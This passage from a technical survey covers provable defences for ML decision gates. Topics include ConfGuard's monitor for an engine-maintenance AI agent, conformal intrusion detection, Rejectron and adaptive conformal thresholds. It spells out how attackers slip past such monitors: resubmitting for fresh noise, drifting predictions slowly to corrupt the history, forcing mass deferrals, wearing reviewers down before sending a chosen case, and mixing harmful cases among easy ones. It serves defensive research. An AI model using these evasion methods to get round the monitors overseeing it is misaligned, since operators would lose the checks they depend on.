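As with RCP1, an attacker can resubmit a rejected input to get new noise. If the gate accepts an altered input 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 88%. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) warns of this problem and recommends avoiding randomness where possible. Full smoothing also uses noise, but it averages over so many noisy copies of the input that its decision rarely changes between attempts.

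The operator could reuse the same secret noise whenever an identical input is resubmitted, but the attacker could change one pixel to get new noise. Limiting the number of similar submissions from one source would be more useful.

Small error rates also accumulate across different decisions. Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that if an attack adds at most $\eta$ to the miss rate of each of $H$ decisions, the bound on the chance of at least one failure rises by at most $H\eta$. An extra 0.1 percentage points per decision could therefore raise the bound by up to 20 percentage points over 200 decisions.

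## Engine maintenance and network intrusion: using what the attacker cannot change

A norm-bounded robust set covers changes up to a chosen size, which the operator has to guess. In some domains, known facts limit the attacker instead. An engine with 100 flights left today cannot have 150 left next week unless someone repairs it, and an intruder who controls every packet they send doesn't write the server's replies. Two systems from 2026 base their checks on facts like these.

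### Predicting when an engine will fail

Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *ConfGuard*, describe a monitor for an AI agent that schedules engine maintenance. A neural network reads the last 30 cycles of sensor data, where a cycle is one period of use, such as a flight. It predicts how many cycles remain before failure, up to a cap of 125, and a conformal interval extends 28 cycles either side of the prediction. The agent should order urgent work if the bottom of the interval is below 25 cycles, do nothing if it is above 60, and otherwise order an inspection. (The printed formula uses the top of the interval for urgent work, but the prediction would then have to be negative, and the reported results fit only the bottom.)

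An attacker who alters sensor readings can cause a false alarm on a healthy engine (more than 60 cycles left) or suppress repairs on a failing one (fewer than 25). To handle text that an attacker plants in the maintenance manuals, a separate check rejects any order whose urgency doesn't match the interval.

Small sensor changes can greatly alter these predictions. *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)* (2020) reports an engine whose predicted life fell from 132 to 78 under attack. In tests by Arunkumar and colleagues, a single fixed pattern of changes shifted predictions by 65 cycles on average and caused false alarms on 70% of healthy windows (30-cycle stretches of data).

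*No Need to Know Physics* (2020) tested four published detectors for industrial plants and found that they missed fake sensor signals that broke physical laws. Training a detector on normal data may not teach it those laws, so ConfGuard uses an explicit physical rule.

### The rule and the slack

Remaining life never rises, and it falls by one cycle per cycle. If the network predicted 100 cycles ten cycles ago, it should predict about 90 now. The monitor takes the last 30 predictions it accepted for the engine, subtracts each one's age, and uses the median as a reference. Write $f$ for the new prediction, $f_i$ for an earlier one and $j_i$ for its age in cycles. The monitor accepts the new prediction only if

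$$A^{\downarrow}-\tau\ \le\ f\ \le\ A^{\uparrow}+\tau$$

where $A^{\downarrow}$ is the median of $f_i-j_i$ and $\tau$ is a tolerance. The upper reference $A^{\uparrow}$ is the same, except that predictions near the cap keep their full value, because a new engine can stay at the cap for many cycles. The monitor also defers if the interval extends too far below zero.

The slack is the distance between the honest prediction and the reference. An attacker can lower the prediction by at most $f-A^{\downarrow}+\tau$ and raise it by at most $A^{\uparrow}-f+\tau$ without being detected. The limit on lowering is tighter when the interval is already near zero. If the history is honest, these limits hold however the attacker changes the sensors, even if the attacker knows the threshold, because they follow from the acceptance rule.

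The tolerance is about 20 cycles in either direction. If an engine's prediction and reference are both 100, an undetected attack can lower the prediction to about 80, well above the 53 that would trigger urgent work. If both are 70, the same attack lowers the prediction to about 50 and causes a false alarm. To suppress repairs on a failing engine, the attacker would have to raise its prediction by 63 cycles, from around 25 to 88. If the prediction before the attack matches the reference, the rule allows an undetected rise of only about 20.

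### Calibrating on whole engines

The conformal guarantee here limits needless deferrals on unattacked engines. It puts no limit on wrong orders, and only the slack constrains the attacker.

Arunkumar and colleagues could not treat windows as separate calibration cases, because consecutive windows share 29 of their 30 cycles. One rejection can also lead to others, because the monitor does not update its history when it rejects a prediction and may then judge the next windows against an outdated reference. With a five-prediction history, the monitor deferred 14% of clean windows when its threshold was set window by window for a 5% target.

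The method treats each engine's whole history as one case and applies conformal risk control. The loss is the share of an engine's windows that the monitor would defer, and the method multiplies the tolerances by the smallest factor that meets the target. Widening the tolerances can occasionally increase deferrals, so for each factor the method uses the largest loss at that factor or any higher one.

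If the engines are exchangeable, the expected share of deferred windows on a new clean engine is then at most the target. Because the method counts the unseen engine as fully deferred, a 5% target requires at least 19 calibration engines and a 1% target at least 99. With fewer, the only qualifying setting never defers.

The bound applies to the average across engines. With a 30-prediction history, the average engine had 2.3% of its windows deferred, but one engine in ten had 7.6% or more.

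### Results on simulated engines

The main test used all 10,196 windows from 100 engines in C-MAPSS, a simulated jet-engine dataset. The table shows how often a covert attacker, who stays within the accepted range, could cause a wrong order in a single attempt if they can shift a prediction by up to 65 cycles. The fixed range is a simpler monitor that checks only whether the interval leaves the range of possible lifetimes.

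| Monitor | Clean windows deferred | False alarms possible, healthy engines | Suppression possible, failing engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed range | 0.4% | 52.9% | 15.1% |
| Last 5 predictions | 3.4% | 3.3% | 0.5% |
| Last 10 predictions | 3.0% | 4.9% | 0% |
| Last 30 predictions | 2.7% | 4.6% | 0% |

The fixed range also defers much less often, which exaggerates the difference. In a smaller comparison on ten engines, both monitors deferred about 4.5% of clean windows. False alarms were possible on 62.6% of healthy windows with the fixed range and 8.2% with the history.

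A standard outlier detector stopped the fixed attack completely, but an attacker who knew the detector's threshold and worked around it caused false alarms on 50.4% of healthy windows. Adversarial training did about as badly, at 48.5%.

The slack the monitor must allow depends on how good the predictor is. In simulated fleets where predictions on unaltered inputs stayed at the cap and then dropped abruptly, the monitor had to allow large drops, so a covert attacker could cause false alarms on 66% of healthy windows.

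### An attacker who moves slowly

The 4.6% figure assumes that the monitor's history contains no manipulated predictions. But an attacker can lower the prediction a little at every window while staying within the tolerance. Each accepted prediction enters the history and lowers the reference, so the next prediction can go lower still. Against this attacker, false alarms were possible on 63.8% of healthy windows, and the monitor deferred none of the attacked engines before the first wrong order.

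That is no better than the outlier detector's 50.4%, and the outlier detector has no history to corrupt. The comparison is rough, since the patient attacker could place the prediction anywhere within reach, while the attack on the outlier detector had to search. The monitor does slow the attacker down, who needs at least four windows to move a healthy engine's prediction from the cap to a false alarm, and the steady decline remains in the record.

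The suppression result also applies only to a single attempt. A patient attacker suppressed repairs at a rate of 22.1% with or without the monitor. The network itself limited this attack, because sensor changes could typically raise a prediction by only 9 cycles but lower it by 67.

Updating the reference only at inspections, held every 25 cycles, reduced the patient attacker's false alarms to 48.0%. With inspections every 50 cycles, the rate was 65.5%, slightly worse than with the original method, because a reference that old no longer tracks the engine closely.

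### Forcing the system to defer

An attacker can also try to cause deferrals. Arunkumar and colleagues altered sensor readings to push predictions outside the accepted range. The monitor then deferred 96.1% of queries, so it let through almost no wrong orders, but the agent also did almost no work.

If a maintenance planner needs 30 minutes per deferred case, a 2.7% deferral rate on 1,000 clean decisions takes about 14 hours of the planner's time. Under attack, the same 1,000 decisions take about 480 hours, which costs about $43 per decision if the planner's time costs $90 an hour.

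Other gates have the same weakness. An attacker can lower a classifier's confidence, which Ledda and colleagues call an under-confidence attack. Obadinma and colleagues found that lowering confidence takes fewer queries than raising it. If a system acts only when its prediction set contains a single answer, the set-enlarging attack in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) could also force it to defer.

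Arunkumar and colleagues argue that this attack is easy to notice, since the operator knows from calibration what is normal and would see a rise from under 5% to 96%. They did not build or test an alarm based on this. A smaller, less obvious attack could also do harm. Ahsan and Liu (2026), in *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks*, altered harmless messages so that intrusion detectors flagged them, with success rates of 80% to 100%. They estimate that even a small share of such false alarms could lengthen the delay in investigating genuine alerts from 9.5 to 11.4 hours over a day.

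Overloaded reviewers also become less careful. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated approval requests wear people down until they approve by reflex. An attacker could flood the reviewers first and then submit the case they want approved. Loosening the threshold to reduce the load would let a covert attacker do more without triggering a review.

### Calibrating on altered network traffic

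An intrusion detector classifies flows, which are summary records of network connections, as harmless or as a type of attack. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (Li, 2026) uses language models for this and sends a flow to an analyst unless its conformal set holds exactly one label. The simpler of the paper's two defences calibrates on traffic altered as the attacker is expected to alter it, the approach that Qian and Xing studied for images.

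Li tested it on three public benchmarks, with a 95% target, five possible labels and random changes to the features an attacker controls. The weighted method instead reweights clean calibration cases to resemble the altered traffic.

| Benchmark | Coverage, ordinary threshold | Coverage, weighted | Coverage, altered calibration | Average set size, altered calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIKARI-2021 | 84.9% | 89.6% | 94.6% | close to 1 |
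| CIC-IDS-2018 | 39.0% | 38.6% | 95.0% | 4.2 |
| RT-IoT2022 | 9.0% | 50.6% | 96.7% | at least 2.4 |

The last figure is a lower limit calculated from how the model ranked the labels. Calibrating on altered traffic restored coverage on all three benchmarks, but the sets were useful only on HIKARI-2021, where the model still ranked the right label first on 92% of flows. It ranked the right label first on 32% of flows on CIC-IDS-2018 and 15% on RT-IoT2022. Changing the threshold can't improve the ranking, so the sets for those two benchmarks have to include most of the labels to maintain coverage.

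The guarantee covers random changes like those used in calibration. When an attacker tried 20 changes per flow on CIC-IDS-2018 and kept the one that most reduced the model's confidence in the right label, coverage fell to about 87% for one model and 76% to 79% for another.

### A score the attacker cannot move

The other defence removes every feature the attacker can change. This idea is older than conformal intrusion detection. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) improved malware detectors by adding features that an attacker cannot change without breaking the malware. Li combines the idea with a coverage guarantee.

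Let $\phi(x)$ be the features of flow $x$ that the attacker cannot change, and let the nonconformity score $s(\phi(x),y)$ depend only on these features and the label $y$. If a permitted edit turns $x$ into $x'$, then $\phi(x')=\phi(x)$, so every label keeps its score and the prediction set stays the same. Coverage under attack therefore equals ordinary coverage, even if the attacker knows the model, the threshold and the right label.

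The robust sets of Gendler and colleagues allow for a rise in the score and loosen the threshold to match. Li expresses both cases in one formula. If $S$ is the right label's score, $\hat q$ the threshold and $G$ the most an attacker can raise that score, the coverage lost is

$$\Pr(\hat q-G<S\le\hat q)$$

Robust sets put an upper limit on $G$. Removing the features makes $G$ zero however much those features change, so there is no limit to loosen.

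The defender has to delete both the features the attacker edits directly and any features that depend on them. For example, an attacker who controls the number of packets also controls the packet rate. Li found these dependent features by randomly changing the controllable ones and recalculating the rest, then removed any that changed.

### What the model loses

Li tested the invariant score only on the RT-IoT2022 dataset, which covers internet-connected devices. Five of the 20 fields that originally described a flow remained: its duration and four measures of the replies (packet count, total payload, the count of one type of flag and the initial window size). The model no longer receives the number, size or timing of the packets the attacker sent.

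| Features used | Clean accuracy | Coverage under attack | Average set size, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.4–99.6% | 0–0.6% | 0.94–0.96 |
| Only those the attacker cannot change | 85.7–92.2% | same as clean | 1.10–1.44 |

The ranges cover three language models. The attacker made 20 attempts in each of nine runs, and none changed any character of what the restricted model read. This result is more a check on the software than evidence of resistance, because the attack could edit only fields that Li had removed or that did not affect the remaining fields.

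The loss of 7 to 14 percentage points raises the error rate at least eightfold, from under 1% to between 8% and 14%. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) notes that even very accurate detectors raise too many false alarms when real attacks are rare, so analysts would notice the increase.

A compromise version removed only the features the attacker controls directly and kept the dependent ones. For one model, this version had 94.2% clean accuracy, compared with 85.7% for the fully restricted version, and lost only 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points of coverage under attack. But the attacker in that test had 20 tries, and a better search might reduce coverage further.

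Randomized smoothing can keep every feature while adding noise only to those the attacker controls. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), Li certified correct labels on 55% to 100% of flows in HIKARI-2021 and CIC-IDS-2018. The certificate covers only changes up to a limited size, and it requires 220 model runs per flow.

### Deciding what the attacker can change

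The exact guarantee depends on the list of permitted edits being correct, and researchers disagree about that list. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) counts a flow's duration as something the attacker controls, but not the victim's replies. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts the duration as well as the number and total size of the reply packets. Under the second list, an attacker could change three of Li's five remaining fields.

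Flow duration is the clearest problem. In the smoothing paper, Li accepts that attackers on RT-IoT2022 choose the delays between their packets. An attacker can therefore lengthen a flow by waiting before sending the last packet. Li's search for dependent features would miss this effect if the software that recalculates those features doesn't update the duration.

*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) points out that changing real traffic has side effects on other features, so tests that edit features directly tend to overstate what attackers can achieve. The collapse to almost zero coverage may therefore be worse than what real attackers could cause. But a side effect could also change a field listed as fixed, such as the size of a reply when the attacker requests a larger file.

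ConfGuard's physical rule is harder to dispute, though a repair does increase an engine's remaining life. The operator would have to reset the history after each repair, and an attacker who could fake a repair record could also reset the history.

### What else the operator must trust

Both systems depend on the attacker being unable to change the model, the threshold or the code that applies it. They also need trustworthy calibration data. If an attacker added engines with erratic predictions to ConfGuard's calibration set, the tolerance would widen and more attacks could go undetected.

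Calibration data can be unsuitable even when nobody has tampered with it. When Arunkumar and colleagues calibrated on one kind of simulated fleet and deployed on another, deferrals averaged 4.0% but reached 6.1% in one of ten runs. Their only real machine, a compressor unit from the Porto metro, had two recorded failures, but the method needs 19 histories. They calibrated window by window instead and deferred 7.5% of clean windows.

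ConfGuard depends on its history of accepted predictions, which the patient attacker corrupts. Li's method scores each flow separately and has no such history, but it assumes the software that records the flow is trustworthy.

Li's theorem also assumes that the flow, before any edits, comes from the same population as the calibration flows. A new kind of intrusion violates this assumption, and if its replies look like ordinary traffic, the attacker does not need to edit anything.

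## Guarantees when the attacker may submit any input

The certificates for images assume that the attacker makes only small changes, and the engine and network monitors assume that some facts lie outside the attacker's control. Neither assumption holds for spammers trying to get explicit images past a filter, who may paste a large coloured rectangle over the picture. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) use this example to ask what guarantees are still possible for a classifier when the attacker may submit any input.

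The classifier must be able to abstain, because nobody can predict the label of an input that resembles nothing in the training data. But if the rule for abstaining is fixed and accepts even one input that the classifier gets wrong, an attacker can submit that input a thousand times. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore let the learner see the whole batch of test inputs, without labels, before it decides which to reject. The learner can then detect a thousand near-copies of one image, even if each looks normal on its own.

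### Rejecting where consistent classifiers disagree

Their algorithm, Rejectron, works with a fixed class of possible classifiers and runs as follows.

1. Train a classifier $h$ on $n$ labelled examples from the ordinary population.
2. Receive a batch of $n$ test inputs. They began as genuine draws from the same population, but an attacker who knows $h$, the data and the algorithm may have replaced any number of them.
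3. Search the class for a classifier that agrees with $h$ on every training example and disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
4. If they disagree on more than a share $r$ of the batch, reject every input on which they disagree and search again. Otherwise stop, and accept $h$'s answers on whatever remains.

The theorem sets

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{2d\log_2(2n)}{n}}+\frac{\log_2(1/\delta)}{n}$$

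where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. With probability at least $1-\delta$, two limits then hold together, whatever the attacker submits. The accepted answers are wrong on at most a share $r$ of the batch, and the rejected region contains at most a share $r$ of the original genuine inputs.

The limit on errors follows from the search. The true labelling rule agrees with $h$ on all the training data, so it is one of the candidates in step 3. If $h$ were wrong on more than a share $r$ of the batch, the true rule would disagree with $h$ on those inputs, and the algorithm could not have stopped.

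The training data limits needless rejections. Rejectron never rejects a training example, since all its classifiers agree on those. Each round removes more than a fraction $r$ of the batch, so there are fewer than $1/r$ rounds and the rejected region stays fairly simple. A simple region that contains none of the $n$ training examples is unlikely to contain many genuine test inputs, because the training examples and genuine inputs come from the same population.

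The proof assumes that the true rule belongs to the class, that it does not change between training and use, and that the training labels are correct.

### An example with intervals

Suppose each input is a number, and the true rule labels numbers inside one unknown interval as harmful and all others as harmless. The 1,000 training examples all happen to be harmless, so $h$ labels every input harmless. The learner sets $r$ to 2%, or 20 inputs in a batch of 1,000.

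The attacker knows that the harmful interval lies in a gap between two neighbouring training examples, and puts 50 harmful inputs there. A classifier that marks only this gap as harmful matches $h$ on all the training data and differs from it on those 50 inputs, so Rejectron rejects the gap. Rejecting an average gap excludes only about one genuine test input.

The attacker could instead spread the 50 inputs over 50 gaps. Any interval that covers two gaps also covers the harmless training example between them, so no candidate disagrees with $h$ on many inputs, and Rejectron accepts all 50. But the true interval fits inside a single gap, so at most one of the 50 is harmful. The attacker does best by putting about 20 harmful inputs in that gap, which gets 2% of the batch wrongly accepted.

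If harmful inputs could lie in many small, separate regions, the spread-out attack would succeed. The learner would then need a richer hypothesis class, and because that class has a higher VC dimension, it would need more data for the same guarantee.

### How much data the guarantee needs

Intervals have a VC dimension of 2. With 10,000 training examples, 10,000 test inputs and $\delta=1\%$, the theorem limits errors and needless rejections to 7.6% each. Lowering both limits to 1% requires about 830,000 training examples and as many test inputs. An operator with 10,000 of each could hold errors to 1%, but the limit on needless rejections would rise to 57%.

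A neural network with a million weights typically has a VC dimension $d$ of at least a million, so the bound exceeds 100% unless $n$ is above about 50 million. A better algorithm could not improve much on this in general, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes every learner's errors and needless rejections add up to at least a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$. Without an attacker, the error shrinks roughly as $d/n$.

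The guarantee is also weaker when no classifier in the class is perfect. If the best classifier in the class is wrong on 1% of cases, no learner can guarantee that errors and needless rejections both stay below $\sqrt{0.01/8}$, or 3.5%.

As with the proxy certificate, the guarantee limits errors as a share of all submitted inputs, not of accepted ones. It does not limit the total number of rejections, so an attacker can still force the system to defer.

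### Tests on letters and traffic signs

Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on eight handwritten letters. For half of the test set, they took one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 copies of it, each with one pixel slightly changed. A simplified version of their method, which trains a second classifier to tell test inputs from training inputs, had a low error rate and few needless rejections at a suitable threshold.

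For comparison, they ran SelectiveNet, which learns when to abstain without using the test batch. They report an error rate of 76.78% on the adversarial test set. Half of that set was unaltered letters, on which SelectiveNet's error rate was 0.02%, so the 76.78% is probably the error rate on the altered half alone.

The method did worse with a deep network on photographs of traffic signs. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (2021) reports that the method accepted images with imperceptible changes, which caused many errors. It also rejected every image that was slightly brighter, even though the classifier labelled those correctly.

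Searching a class for the classifier that disagrees most can also take too long. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) showed that the problem is as hard as learning from data with errors in only one of the two labels. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gave the first complete efficient algorithms for some basic classes, including classifiers with a flat boundary. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extended the approach to systems that imitate demonstrated behaviour and must decide when to stop.

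### One input at a time

Most gates must decide on each input as it arrives, without waiting for a batch. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that must answer or abstain under this constraint. In each of $T$ rounds, an attacker either inserts an input of their choice or lets a genuine one through. After responding, the learner receives the correct label but no indication of whether the input was inserted. Its loss counts every wrong answer and every abstention on a genuine input, but not abstentions on inserted inputs.

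Suppose inputs are numbers, and those above an unknown cutoff are positive. If the learner had to answer every time, the attacker could force mistakes indefinitely by submitting numbers from the gap between the highest known negative and the lowest known positive. A learner that abstains inside the gap never makes a mistake. It abstains on a genuine input only if that input is closer to the cutoff than every earlier genuine input on its side. At most two of the first $n$ genuine inputs are the closest on their side, and the latest is equally likely to be any of the $n$, so the learner abstains on it with probability at most $2/n$. Over 10,000 rounds, that adds up to at most about 20 needless abstentions on average. The attacker's inputs cannot increase this number, because they are correctly labelled and so can only narrow the gap.

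If the candidate rules are intervals, a learner that answers only when it is certain would abstain almost every time, because a tiny interval could lie almost anywhere. To answer more often, a learner has to risk some mistakes, and it should do so where a mistake would rule out many candidate rules.

### When the learner knows the input distribution

Goel and colleagues found such a strategy for any class with a finite VC dimension $d$, provided the learner knows the distribution of genuine inputs. It makes at most $d^2\log T$ mistakes and $6d$ needless abstentions on average. They conjectured that $d^2$ could be reduced to $d$. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) proved this conjecture.

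Let $V$ be the set of rules the learner has not yet ruled out. $V$ shatters $k$ inputs if it contains a rule for each of their $2^k$ possible labellings. Write $\rho_k(V)$ for the probability that $V$ shatters $k$ fresh genuine inputs. Blanchard and colleagues combine these probabilities into one measure of how much is still undecided:

$$\Theta(V)=\sum_{k=0}^{d}\beta^k\rho_k(V)$$

For each new input, the learner calculates what $\Theta$ would become under either label. If both values are above three quarters of the current one, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label with the larger value, so a mistake cuts $\Theta$ to at most three quarters. $\Theta$ starts no higher than $(1+\beta)^d$ and never falls below 1, because the true rule always stays in $V$. After $M$ mistakes, therefore, $(3/4)^M(1+\beta)^d\ge 1$, which gives

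$$M\le\frac{d\ln(1+\beta)}{\ln(4/3)}$$

$\Theta$ can stay large under both labels only if the new input extends many shattered sets by one member. For a genuine input, the total weight of these extensions averages at most $\Theta/\beta$, because each larger set already counts $\beta$ times as much in $\Theta$. The model abstains only when this weight exceeds $\Theta/2$, which happens for a genuine input with probability at most $2/\beta$.

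With $\beta=T$, the learner abstains needlessly at most twice on average. With $d=10$ and 10,000 rounds, it makes at most 320 mistakes, compared with about 920 under the earlier bound. For a million rounds, the limit rises only to 480, even if the attacker inserts every input and reacts to each decision.

No operator knows the distribution this precisely. Edelman and Goel (2026) note in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that the number of samples needed to directly estimate the probabilities in the original algorithm grows as a power of $T$, with an exponent proportional to $d$.

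### When the distribution is unknown

Estimating the shattering probabilities from past inputs, the obvious substitute, is unreliable because the attacker supplied some of those inputs. An attacker can push the estimate towards zero by inserting many copies of one input, making it appear that little remains undecided.

Edelman and Goel proved that some loss is unavoidable, even for a class with a VC dimension of 1. Their attacker divides the rounds into about $\sqrt T$ blocks. The inputs in each block come from about $\sqrt T$ possibilities. Only one of these is positive, and the learner can't tell which from earlier blocks. One block, chosen at random, is genuine, and the attacker inserts all the others. Since the blocks look alike, each abstention has about a 1 in $\sqrt T$ chance of falling on a genuine input. Until the positive input appears, each prediction has a similar chance of being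 wrong. Either way, the learner loses about $1/\sqrt T$ per round, or about $\sqrt T$ in total.

Goel and colleagues had already come close to this limit for classes with a VC dimension of 1 and for rectangles. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee for every class with a finite VC dimension. Its algorithm, AbstainBoost, considers every small set of rounds that might be genuine, runs a separate learner on each, and combines their votes. One of these learners has only genuine data, and the combined system does nearly as well as that learner.

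This shows that learning is possible, but there are far too many learners to run. The bound on needless abstentions is also weak. Even if its unstated constant were 1 and $d=1$, it would exceed the number of rounds, $T$, until $T$ reached about half a billion.

Blanchard and colleagues replace both the estimate and the vote with a count of sets of past inputs whose labels the rest of the history does not determine, and they give older inputs more weight. The count does not need to describe the genuine distribution, so the attacker's copies can't distort it in the same way. The table omits constants and, in the third and fourth rows, logarithmic factors.

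| Result | Distribution | Mistakes | Needless abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | known | $d^2\log T$ | $d$ |
| Blanchard and colleagues | known | $d\log T$ | at most 2 |
| Goel and colleagues, $d=1$ | unknown | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ |
| Yu and Blanchard | unknown | $T^{3/4}$ | $d^2T^{3/4}$ |
| Blanchard and colleagues | unknown | $\sqrt{dT}$ | $\sqrt{dT}$ |

The last row matches a lower bound, so no learner can improve on it by more than a constant factor. With $d=1$ and 10,000 rounds, a learner that doesn't know the distribution may make up to 650 mistakes, compared with 32 for one that does.

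The last two rows also assume that the attacker fixes all the insertions in advance. Against an attacker who reacts to the learner's decisions, the known guarantees cover only certain classes. The $\sqrt T$ bounds of Goel and colleagues still hold for classes with a VC dimension of 1 and for rectangles, and Edelman and Goel prove a bound of about $T^{2/3}$ for straight-line boundaries in the plane. For flat boundaries in higher dimensions, the known bounds contain factors so large that they guarantee nothing even at a million rounds. The proof for the last row needs only exchangeability, so the attacker may choose the genuine inputs too, as long as those arrive in random order.

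All these learners must find out when an accepted answer was wrong. Yu and Blanchard, and later Blanchard and colleagues, also handle the case where the label stays hidden after an abstention. With a confidence gate, a reviewer usually supplies the right answer for deferred cases, but nobody checks the accepted ones. An operator who wants these guarantees would have to check accepted answers as well.

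### What a robust detector implies

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, showed that detecting adversarial images has a limited advantage over classifying them correctly when the attacker has a perturbation budget. Many researchers have tried detection because abstaining looks easier than answering correctly.

A detector is robust on an image at distance $\varepsilon$ if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels each version within $\varepsilon$. Tramèr turns such a detector into a classifier that never abstains and is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$. If the detector accepts an image, the classifier copies its label. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches within $\varepsilon/2$ for any image that the detector accepts and copies the detector's label for that image.

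Suppose an attacker has moved an image by at most $\varepsilon/2$. The search will find an image the detector accepts, because the original is within range and the detector accepts it. Whatever image the search finds is at most $\varepsilon/2$ from the attacked image, so it is at most $\varepsilon$ from the original. The detector correctly labels every image it accepts within that distance, so the classifier is right. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

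For a neural network, the search is too slow to be practical. But it needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a shortage of data limits robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power does. If so, a detector that implies an implausibly good classifier is probably less robust than its designers believe.

He applied this test to 14 published detectors, and 12 failed it. One had a reported robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 for changes of total length 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy for changes half as long (1.45), but the best known classifier in 2021 reached only 30% at that length. Most of the designers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks. Results with proofs fit the theory much better. A certified classifier reached 39% at a per-pixel budget of 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

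The reduction barely constrains a gate that accepts few inputs. Tramèr counts the rejection of an unaltered image as an error, so a gate that accepts 8% of images implies a classifier that is robust on at most 8% of them, which would be unsurprising. His result rules out easy gains for gates meant to accept nearly all unaltered inputs and stop nearly all attacks.

Tramèr's result does not contradict Rejectron's guarantee, which covers only the inputs in the batch. Tramèr's classifier would search for accepted images nearby, and the guarantee does not cover images that nobody submitted. The sequential guarantees likewise count mistakes only on the inputs that arrive.

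In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) combine the two lines of work by letting the learner see the attacked test images and reject those near its decision boundary. They take the rejection rule from Tramèr's proof that a robust classifier yields a detector. In theory, adding rejection triples the size of the changes the learner can tolerate, although the method may fail to find a suitable classifier. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, a practical version reached 73.9% robust accuracy. The best standard classifier they cite reached 66.6%, but it had to answer every image and could not see the test set.

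### A threshold that moves after every error

The approaches above restrict the labelling rule. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about the data at all. Their method adjusts the conformal threshold after every case. Let $\alpha$ be the target rate of misses, $\alpha_t$ the rate the method currently aims for, and $m_t$ equal to 1 if the set misses the true answer and 0 otherwise. Then

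$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-m_t)$$

where $\gamma$ is a small step size. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$ and makes the next set larger, and a hit does the reverse.

If $\alpha_t$ drops below 0, the set includes every answer, so it cannot miss and $\alpha_t$ rises again. If $\alpha_t$ goes above 1, the set is empty, so it must miss and $\alpha_t$ falls. Each step is smaller than $\gamma$, so $\alpha_t$ always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Adding up the steps over $T$ rounds with $M$ misses gives

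$$\alpha_{T+1}=\alpha_1+\gamma(\alpha T-M)$$

and putting in the two limits on $\alpha_{T+1}$ gives

$$\alpha T-\frac{1-\alpha_1+\gamma}{\gamma}\ \le\ M\ \le\ \alpha T+\frac{\alpha_1+\gamma}{\gamma}$$

With $\alpha=\alpha_1=0.1$, a step size of 0.005 and 10,000 rounds, the number of misses must lie between 819 and 1,021. Gibbs and Candès give a symmetric bound, which puts the miss rate within about 1.8 percentage points of the 10% target. The rate can fall that far below the target, which is harmless, but it can exceed the target by only 0.21 points.

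The argument doesn't use probability, so it holds against an attacker who knows the model, the threshold and every past case. A larger step size tightens the bound but makes the sets swing between too large and too small. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on share prices, where it kept coverage close to 90% through the 2008 financial crisis, but share prices are not chosen to exploit the threshold.

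The method needs the true answer after every round, which a gate may not get for the cases it accepts. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) covers the case where the learner sees the true label only if the set contained it. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) only requires each label to arrive with a fixed probability, which an operator could arrange by checking a random sample of cases.

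Even with every label, the guarantee does not limit which cases the sets get wrong. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits offset one miss. An attacker can mix one harmful case with nine easy ones indefinitely, or let ordinary traffic supply the easy ones. The roughly 1,000 permitted misses could then all be fraudulent loans of the maximum size.

An operator who can measure harm can replace $m_t$ with the harm done in each round, on a scale from 0 to 1. The upper limit still holds as long as the gate defers everything when $\alpha_t$ is below 0. With a target of 0.001 and the same step size, the total harm over 10,000 rounds is at most about 11 times the most harm a single round can do, however the attacker spreads it across rounds.
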